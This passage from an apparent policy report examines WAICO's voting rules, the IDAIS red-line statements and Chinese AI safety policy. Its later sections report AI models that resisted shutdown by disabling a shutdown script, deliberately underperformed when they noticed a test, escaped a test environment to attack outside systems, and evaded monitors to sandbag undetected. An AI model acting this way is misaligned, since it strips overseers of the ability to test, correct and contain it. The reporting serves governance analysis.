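Magliveras gets slightly different results. He writes that with 29 members, any 13 can carry a decision, and that with three members, one vote is enough. His figures work if somebody abstains, because in normal UN usage a member that abstains is present but not voting. If 20 of the 29 members attend and one abstains, 13 votes out of 19 are enough. If all 20 vote, 13 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. Similarly, if two of the three members attend and one abstains, the other can decide alone, but if both vote, one vote is only half.

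Abstentions could also matter in the full organization. Suppose 26 of 38 members attend and 14 of them abstain because they have no view on some technical standard. Twelve votes remain, and eight of those carry the decision. Governments with few AI specialists are the most likely to abstain on such a question, so a small group that cares about the standard and has drafted it could get it adopted without persuading a majority of the members present.

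When all members attend, blocking a decision takes fewer votes than passing one. Ten votes would have been enough to block among the first 29 members, and 13 would be enough among 38. The first 29 included ten African states, and the 37 identified so far include 13. If all 13 ratified and voted together, they could block any decision by themselves. They could also do so by staying away, since the remaining 25 members would be one short of the required attendance. Nothing suggests that they plan to act as a bloc, but China cannot take the Council's agreement for granted.

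Magliveras describes no veto and no extra votes for large contributors, so China appears to have one vote, the same as Dominica. In principle, 26 members could adopt a threshold that China opposed. But China proposed the organization, hosts its headquarters and is likely to be among its largest funders, so few governments would want to outvote it on a question that mostly concerns Chinese companies.

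WAICO's first sessions may matter more than later ones. Only states that have ratified count as members when calculating the quorum and votes. If WAICO begins with three members, including China and Russia, those two could hold a valid session without the third and make every decision themselves. Those decisions might include the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the approval of new applicants. States that ratify later could try to change the rules, but they would need the votes, and keeping a rule is usually easier than replacing it. A government that cares how WAICO handles safety therefore has a reason to ratify early.

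### What a limit would require

Magliveras describes no power to define a dangerous capability, demand test results, send inspectors or punish a member. He does not discuss every article, so the ones he leaves out could contain such a power. That seems unlikely, because he is interested in whether WAICO could produce binding rules, and an inspection clause would have been his best evidence. By contrast, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency gives it the right to send inspectors to projects under its safeguards.

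Magliveras is nonetheless fairly hopeful. He thinks that WAICO might produce hard law on AI through binding principles and guidelines, without another treaty, and that the UN would then find it difficult to leave the organization out of its own discussions. The claim that these would be binding is the weak point, because an international organization can normally bind its members only where they have given it that power, and WAICO's members have asked it to align, coordinate, build consensus and share. Lawyers do accept that an organization may have powers that its functions imply. The function of aligning technical standards plausibly implies a power to recommend a standard, but a power to order a government to halt a training run is much harder to infer.

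A WAICO limit would therefore most likely be a recommendation. For example, the Council could advise members not to buy any model until somebody has tested whether it helps a novice make a known pathogen. It could ask a subsidiary committee to write the test, and members could agree to accept one another's results, as China proposed in its 2025 Action Plan. The present agreement seems to allow all of this. Such a limit might apply at a low level of danger and reach governments that would never have written one alone, but it would not bind them.

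A binding limit would need an amendment or a separate protocol, and each government would have to consent to it. Developers would also have to open their models to outsiders. A WAICO limit on development would fall almost entirely on Chinese firms, while their American competitors carried on outside the organization. China would have little reason to agree unless the United States accepted a similar limit elsewhere.

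WAICO could also work through the UN, since one of its functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work. Its 38 signatories have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. If they agreed on a threshold before the Global Dialogue, they would have an advantage over governments without one. The result would still be a recommendation, but it would have the support of far more states than one from WAICO alone.

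It is unclear whether members would want WAICO to set limits. Guo said that it will focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder of the World Artificial Intelligence*, from the Belarusian Ministry of Communications and Informatization, presents the organization as a way to unite countries' efforts in developing AI technologies. The official account of the signing, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), does include safety, as part of a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" for AI. But WAICO's most distinctive function is its platform for matching supply and demand, and if members judge it by the deals it arranges, it will be reluctant to restrict what they buy.

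Some WAICO founders have called for stricter AI oversight outside the organization. In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, initiated a declaration that urges AI companies to adopt safety protocols, mandatory testing and independent evaluation. It also invites UN members to consider an international institute to set standards for AI and oversee it. The supporters include Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, according to *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ*, a report on the Russian regional site 72news.ru that relays the agency RIA Novosti. All three countries had signed the WAICO agreement two months earlier.

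Those three governments could put the same requests to WAICO's Council. Kazakhstan may be the best placed to do so, since its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has praised China's leadership in founding WAICO and said the organization could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. If all 38 members voted, the three would need 23 more votes to pass a recommendation. So far, they have proposed creating the overseer they want outside WAICO, which may reflect their view of what WAICO is for.

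## Which red lines have Chinese scientists endorsed?

Some of China's best-known scientists have agreed on things that an AI system must never be able to do, which WAICO's members have not. These scientists have met Western colleagues at five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since October 2023, each of which ended in a joint statement. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, convened the first with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research group FAR.AI.

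The first dialogue met near Oxford, and CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published its statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to define red lines and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies, but they did not say where the lines should be. Before releasing a system, developers would have to convince regulators that it would not cross a line, and for the most advanced models they would have to do so during training too. The signatories also recommended compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

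A developer can shut down every copy of a model only while it holds them all, so the rule could not work for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### The five Beijing red lines

The second dialogue, in March 2024, said where the lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories meant to extend later:

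- Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build another system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help. An agent that could move its own parameters to a rented server unaided would cross this line. An engineer who used a model to write training code would not.
- Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent that gave itself administrator rights it didn't need might be in breach, depending on what "unduly" means.
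- Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Repeating a textbook would presumably be allowed, but guiding a novice past the steps where novices usually fail would not.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
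- Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from being *able* to do these things, even if it never does them. Under a literal reading, a developer could not comply by training a model to refuse, because the ability would still be there. The signatories did not choose between this reading and a looser one, under which a model that reliably refuses is not able to attack anyone in practice.

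The choice of reading now matters because OpenAI's Astra, which is on sale, has probably crossed the cyber line on the literal reading. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so it is hard to see how it could be incapable of causing serious financial losses. OpenAI's added refusals and monitoring would satisfy only the looser reading. Astra is also close to the deception line because it can underperform in tests undetected when instructed to evade its monitors.

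For enforcement, the signatories proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its rules meet a common standard, as judged by an international audit. This would give developing states a real role, since an offender would lose access to their markets too. But they would have to be willing to turn down a cheap and useful model.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the third dialogue in September 2024, kept the Beijing lines and proposed early-warning thresholds below them. Models under these thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training. The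 statement also called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together and for research into ways for states to check one another's claims.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was mostly about deception. Its signatories reported that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization whose head signed the statement, points out in its *Special Edition* that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. The signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted more work on systems designed to be safe from the start.

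Shanghai added verification to the red lines and described them as limits on behaviour. A ban on an action is easier to apply than a ban on an ability, because it is easier for investigators to show that an agent copied itself than to show that it never could. But a ban on an action is also looser, since a developer may keep a model that can cross a line as long as the model doesn't do so.

The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, went further in this direction. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the dialogue's statement in both languages. The statement deals with misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, mentions loss of control only as a later danger, and does not use the phrase "red line". The signatories expected people with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

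They asked governments and developers to agree on cyber thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. They wanted these written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Defenders would get the model early so they could fix the flaws it found, and developers would verify the identity of anyone using the most advanced functions. For biology, they proposed levels of oversight like those for laboratories that handle pathogens, with early access for the authorities. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, because safeguards added later are easy to remove.

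Much of this resembles what OpenAI did with Astra a few months later, except that a law would require it. The scientists did not withdraw the Beijing lines, but they may have decided a modest rule that governments could adopt quickly was worth more than a prohibition nobody was preparing to enforce. They also left the size of the catastrophe vague. The English text puts it at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the official Chinese translation puts it at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

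### Testing a model against a line

The most detailed Chinese attempt to turn red lines into tests is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It is a voluntary guideline for developers of general-purpose models. It builds on the "AI-45° law" of the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who argues that safety should improve in proportion to capability, along a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

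*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes a yellow line as an early warning that a system is approaching a red one. The Venice statement, which two of the laboratory's scientists had signed three months earlier, contains essentially the same idea.

The framework covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion. According to the laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testers consider, for each area, the environment in which people will use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. They then place the model in one of three zones.

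| Zone | Position | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine release and continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the yellow and red lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspension of development, release or both |

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. The environment is a public service in which the model can run code, and the threat is a criminal gang with an ordinary account. If the model solves textbook exercises but cannot combine the steps of an attack, it is green and the release goes ahead. If it gets through most of an attack and fails only against a well-defended network, the testers might judge it yellow, and the developer could restrict it to verified security firms. If the gang could use it to shut down a power grid, the model is red and the developer has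 to stop.

Because the assessment covers the environment as well as the model, the developer could presumably move the model out of the red zone by removing its tools or ending public access. If so, the laboratory's red line is more like a catastrophic threshold than like the outright prohibitions agreed in Beijing.

The laboratory tested 18 models and reported that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research either, so any yellow results were in the other five areas. These findings were reassuring in July 2025, but the cyber result is now out of date because a model with Astra's abilities would be very unlikely to be rated green for cyber offence.

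Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed three of the IDAIS statements, co-authored *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate set of tests. The test for loss of control may take longest to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) still lists assessing that risk as a research priority, which suggests there is no settled method yet.

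### The Global Call's deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The risks it lists include engineered pandemics, but also disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. This breadth probably helped attract support, including from people who care little about loss of control. But it leaves diplomats a little over a year to do the hardest part, which is choosing the lines.

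*Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society, one of the Call's organisers, shows how much work remained in February. It reports on a roundtable in Athens that discussed seven areas. Three (loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction) overlap with the Beijing list. The others are manipulation and children's safety, AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. Few governments would accept strict limits in all seven, and the major military powers are especially unlikely to accept them on autonomous weapons.

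UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines among his priorities in July 2026, but governments have not concluded the agreement, and the deadline is very close.

### How strict are the proposals?

All these texts are requests or guidelines, so none is binding. The table compares the limits that would apply if governments and developers did what the signatories asked.

| Text | Level of danger | Activities covered | Force | Checking |
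|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Red lines, not specified | Training and release | Compulsory shutdown | Independent audits |
| Beijing, 2024 | Five red lines, without numbers | Development, release and use | Loss of market access | International audit of national rules |
| Venice, 2024 | Warning thresholds below the red lines | Training, release and later use | Penalties, loss of market access | Independent audits, checks between states |
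| Shanghai, 2025 | Actions AI must never take | Behaviour, before and after release | Mandatory safety evaluations | International body |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Yellow and red lines in seven areas | Development and release | Voluntary | Developers' tests |
| Global Call, 2025 | "Universally unacceptable risks" | All advanced AI providers | International agreement | "Verifiable", method not given |
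| London, 2026 | Cyber thresholds, to be agreed | Mainly release | Legal compact | National testing bodies |

The Venice statement is probably the strictest overall, because it keeps the Beijing red lines, adds an earlier trigger and provides the most checking. The London statement might apply at a lower level of danger than the Beijing one, since a delay is easier to justify than a ban, but it covers less and relies on national testers. It does not require governments to limit which models companies train.

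### Who signed, and whom they represent

Twenty-five people at Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four statements, going by FAR.AI's list and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The table gives the posts they held when they signed, except for Fu Ying, who is listed without one. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in London.

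| Signatory | Post | Statements signed |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, Turing Award winner | All five |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, former president of Baidu | All five (the IDAIS list omits him for Venice) |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xu Wei | Vice dean of a Tsinghua computing institute | Shanghai |
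| He Tianxing | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Director of an AI ethics centre, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI, Peking University professor | Beijing |
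| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of BAAI | Beijing, Venice |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of Zhipu AI | Beijing |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist of Zhipu AI, Tsinghua professor | Venice |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| Tian Suning | Chairman of AsiaInfo | Beijing |
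| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder of Stepfun | Shanghai |
| Lu Chaochao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |
| Yang Chao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
| Fu Jie | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai |
| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Shanghai |
| Hu Naying | Senior business executive at CAICT's AI institute | Shanghai |
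| Gao Qiqi | Professor of international relations, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Pan Xudong | Associate professor, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive of Concordia AI | Shanghai |

The 25 signatories are a tiny share of the Chinese AI community. They would be only 0.25% of 10,000 AI researchers, and China certainly has more than that. Several are diplomats, investors or policy scholars. However, the signatories are much more senior than average, and others share their concern. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI that trained itself could escape human control. Concordia AI says he had not spoken publicly on the subject before.

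The bigger gap among signatories is in developers. Zhipu, ByteDance and Stepfun each had a signatory, but nobody working at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, signed any of the first four statements. Their absence does not prove opposition, since these are small meetings and many people were probably never invited. Even a chief executive's signature does not commit the company to anything.

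Companies have signed much weaker commitments. By July 2025, 22 of them had joined voluntary safety commitments coordinated by CAICT, a government research institute. These cover safety teams, testing and transparency, and the new version, reprinted by the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss, adds the prevention of frontier risks. Concordia AI notes that the commitments don't define those risks and that the companies' disclosures are fairly generic. A company could therefore keep every promise without deciding which models it would refuse to build.

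Some developers put access first. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, spoke after the British-Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at the same conference. According to NetEase's *WAIC 2025*, a self-published article, Yan said that AI must be affordable for everyone and welcomed how quickly open-source models were catching up. He did not deny the risks Hinton had described, but his priority was much closer to what the Chinese government offers developing states. Developers' language may be changing. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, wrote in September 2026 that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's Tang Jie had both recently stressed safety evaluation in public, though doing so falls far short of accepting a red line.

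There is also disagreement about how far science can settle where red lines should go. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records Zhang Ya-Qin's call for continued investment in research to define them, which treats them partly as a technical problem. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua's website, Dong supports independent checks but calls it naive to think that verification can take all the politics out of technology, including the placing of red lines. Dong seems right, because a test can measure how much a model helps a novice with a pathogen, but people still have to decide how much help is acceptable.

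The five joint texts are likely to make Chinese scientists look more united than they are. China, like other countries, probably has many researchers who find loss of control far-fetched, and people who doubt a danger rarely meet to sign statements about it.

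## How much of the scientists' position has entered Chinese state policy?

All five dangers on the scientists' Beijing list now appear in official Chinese guidance, but developers are not required to follow that guidance. Chinese scientists have so far had more success getting officials to take up the subject of extreme risk than getting them to set limits. One reason is that the people who bring these ideas into government can usually advise but not make decisions.

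### How the ideas reach officials

The scientists' most direct route into state policy is briefing the leadership. In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. According to Concordia AI, the expert who briefed them was Zheng Nanning, three months before his public warning in Shanghai. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

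The Politburo can order almost any policy, but outsiders see only summaries of its study sessions and can't tell how much of this came from Zheng. The three systems have since become the standard official answer to AI risk, and Xi Jinping repeated them in July 2026. They are sensible measures for noticing a danger and reacting to it, but the scientists had asked for a decision beforehand on what a system must never be able to do.

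A slower way for the scientists' position to enter policy is through TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 can issue guidance and draft standards, but another part of government has to make them compulsory. Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei help write its guidance, so developers have a say in rules they may later have to follow.

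TC260's new working group on AI safety first met on 31 March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called there for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Four days later, TC260 published six priorities for the year. They included guardrails, the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), chatbots that imitate people, and the protection of personal data. None specifically addressed weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

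State think tanks are another route by which the scientists' position could reach policy. CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, helps set standards and tests models. Two of its staff signed the scientists' Shanghai statement in July 2025. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It based the ranking on three criteria, scoring loss of control very high on severity but low on likelihood and technological maturity.

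CAICT was more worried about models that write code. It tested 15 open-source ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Ranking risks this way makes sense for ordinary product faults, but when a harm is irreversible, waiting until the technology is mature may leave no time to act. CAICT did, however, recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

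Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed an AI law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies. This would give legal force to something like the shutdown rule that the scientists proposed at Oxford. But Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs such a law now. The government announced plans for an AI law in 2023 and has been vaguer about them since. Experts were still drafting versions in October 2026, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed them among its topics.

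Zeng Yi co-led a similar proposal for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In November 2025, he and about 40 other experts recommended international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The scientists' most visible institution is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its supporters present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, government bodies that test advanced models. CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious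 About AI Safety?* names seven of its leading figures: Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai, Xu Wei and Zeng Yi. All except Zhou have signed at least one IDAIS statement.

The initiative they presented in Paris is, unsurprisingly, close to the scientists' position. The English version calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version keeps the red lines but does not mention thresholds, calling only for early warning about such systems. The association's name also differs, with safety first in English and development first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be a way to stress safety abroad and development at home.

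CnAISDA cannot order a developer to do anything. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and its website was only in English. An official of China's economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but its exact place in the state is unclear.

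CnAISDA may also lose its role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from September 2025, predicted that WAICO, the world organisation China was then planning, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260 has since named WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety. If this replacement happens, China will have moved the work from people who worry a lot about extreme risk to an organisation meant mainly for capacity-building.

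### What the official texts contain

In January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing, Premier Li Qiang used their term when he described human control of AI as a red line. He did not name a forbidden capability or say what should happen to a developer that crossed the line.

The tenth point of the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 deals with safety. In it, the Chinese government proposed risk assessments, different treatment for different levels of risk, a testing system, and shared information about threats. China did not propose a catastrophic threshold there or in the tiers of its 2023 Initiative.

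TC260 was much more specific two months later, in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which covers nearly thirty risks and is voluntary (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). One risk is that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, so TC260 recommended keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. The state's experts made this recommendation seven months before the scientists asked for something similar in London, at least for biology and open-weight models. TC260 also recommended that humans keep the final decision and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control. It proposed grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely.

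Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 had far more authority but much less detail. It did not specify which capabilities to limit, at what level, or who would inspect them. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, he asked countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, to set up laws and the three systems from the Politburo session, and to keep AI "always under human control". He also opposed stretching the idea of national security too far in AI.

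The chair's statement from the same conference, published in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, is a little more concrete. Point 7 repeats Xi's safety measures and adds managing AI by tiers and categories. Point 8 identifies a threat from frontier AI to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and calls on leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and deploy frontier models safely. Point 9 says that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and do, and that their behaviour should be traceable. The call for prudence in research matters because it applies before models are released. But the statement is the chair's, and the governments that attended did not have to sign it.

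TC260 went furthest in September 2026. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee or control. The framework describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, others that noticed a test and deliberately did worse in it, and one that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise its score.

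The frameworks now cover the whole Beijing list. Framework 3.0 covers self-improvement, deception of evaluators, autonomous cyberattacks, and models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, which is a form of power seeking. Framework 2.0 already covered weapons. The scientists probably had some influence, since they were warning about these dangers years earlier, but events may have had more. The escape from the test environment closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months before, and TC260 cites industry reports for its examples.

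Framework 3.0 is still guidance. It calls innovation the first priority and, in the same sentence, promises to study "consensus guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. TC260 therefore regards the rules the scientists want as work still to be done.

| Text | Names a capability? | Sets a level? | Binds anyone? | Provides a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang, January 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | No | Proposes levels of risk | No | Proposes a testing system |
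| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Yes, including help with weapons | Grades risk by three general factors | No | Recommends a safety assessment system |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | No | No | No, but it guides officials | Monitoring, with no inspector named |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | Partly, as threats to infrastructure | Proposes tiers | No | Tracing of agents' behaviour |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Yes, including deception and self-improvement | Five grades of risk; catastrophic guidelines still to be studied | No | Asks developers to check safety during training |

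The five grades come from OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary on Framework 3.0. It also points out that the drafters count many other things as AI risks, including foreign export controls and threats to the state's ideology. A government could therefore put a lot of effort into the framework while doing very little about catastrophic risks.

### What "human control" means

Chinese officials called for AI to stay under human control well before the scientists began their dialogues. The Ministry of Science and Technology included the demand in ethical norms it published in 2021, and Xue Lan chaired the advisory body responsible for them. Nearly everyone can agree that humans should control AI, so it matters which kind of loss of control officials have in mind.

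The clearest use is military. In 2024, Xi agreed with US President Joe Biden that humans must remain in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* reports. That commitment specifies the decision and who makes it, but in civilian policy the phrase is much vaguer. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi's 2026 speech, that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

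In the speech, Xi used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控). Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when he applied it specifically to AI. In January he had warned of the same danger, but from future technologies in general. The ministry's English summary leaves the term out.

She doubts, however, that Xi meant what safety researchers mean. They worry about alignment failures, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and perhaps resists correction. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay with a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power. On the essay's view, people might lose control if courts let an AI system decide every case, even if the system did exactly what its developers wanted.

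Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" covers alignment failures but doesn't single them out. Arcesati sees a possible clue in the phrase, since an inherent risk might be a flaw in the model itself, but both words are names of very wide categories in TC260's frameworks. In Framework 3.0, the inherent risks include models that deceive their testers, but also false answers, badly labelled data and foreign restrictions on chip supplies. The secondary risks include escape from human control, along with damage to social structures and the environment.

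Xi's meaning remains unclear, but the regulator's experts are now explicit. Two months after his speech, TC260 described a model disabling its own shutdown script, a classic example of what alignment researchers fear. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, also called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

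The political and technical meanings also overlap. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. The party wants to direct everything important in the country, so it has its own reason to fear such AI.

### Conviction or a seat at the table?

Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and they call the association a "passport" to important conversations. An AI Frontiers article based on their paper contrasts the party leadership's 2024 call for a system to supervise AI safety with what China built, a platform for engaging with foreigners. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, likewise thinks Beijing wants an equal seat where AI standards are set.

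Companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. AI Frontiers reports that no Chinese company had fulfilled the international safety commitments it signed, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek joined the first round of China's domestic commitments in December 2024 but was missing from the second. In July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that China's leading labs still generally treated safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust international safety commitments.

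The best evidence on the other side is work that China did for its own officials. Sheehan and Singer argue that Framework 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at an annual cybersecurity event in China rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and the first framework had already led to new Chinese standards. If the government only wanted to impress foreigners, it would have little need for a plan for its own standards bodies. Framework 3.0 was more useful for diplomacy, as it came out eleven days before Xi met President Trump in Washington. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry cited it the next day, when journalists asked about warnings from American researchers.

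China's leaders also have a growing interest in safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in the DigiChina forum that they saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that these models are close to the frontier, a serious accident could start in a Chinese laboratory. Lu adds that China gains credibility abroad by sharing other countries' concerns, but she leaves open whether China will act on them.

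The two cases are compatible. CnAISDA looks mostly like a diplomatic body, even though its leaders seem sincere, while the CAC and its experts appear to be doing real work on extreme risk. The evidence for that work is stronger now than when Singer and colleagues wrote in mid-2025. But safety still comes second to growth, and a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* was probably right to say in May 2026 that the government had started considering the subject but hadn't made up its mind. A rule that held Chinese developers back would be much better evidence of conviction than another framework.

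### Is there a binding rule?

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Its main binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. They govern how companies handle training data and require some companies to file with the regulator and pass a security assessment before launch. According to Singer and colleagues, these assessments are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive content.

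The tech analyst Poe Zhao writes in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing right to follow a model's training. The system's duties apply only to companies that offer a public service in mainland China, so a company that trained a dangerous model for internal use would apparently fall outside them. A company that offered a model only to customers in Africa or Latin America might also fall outside them.

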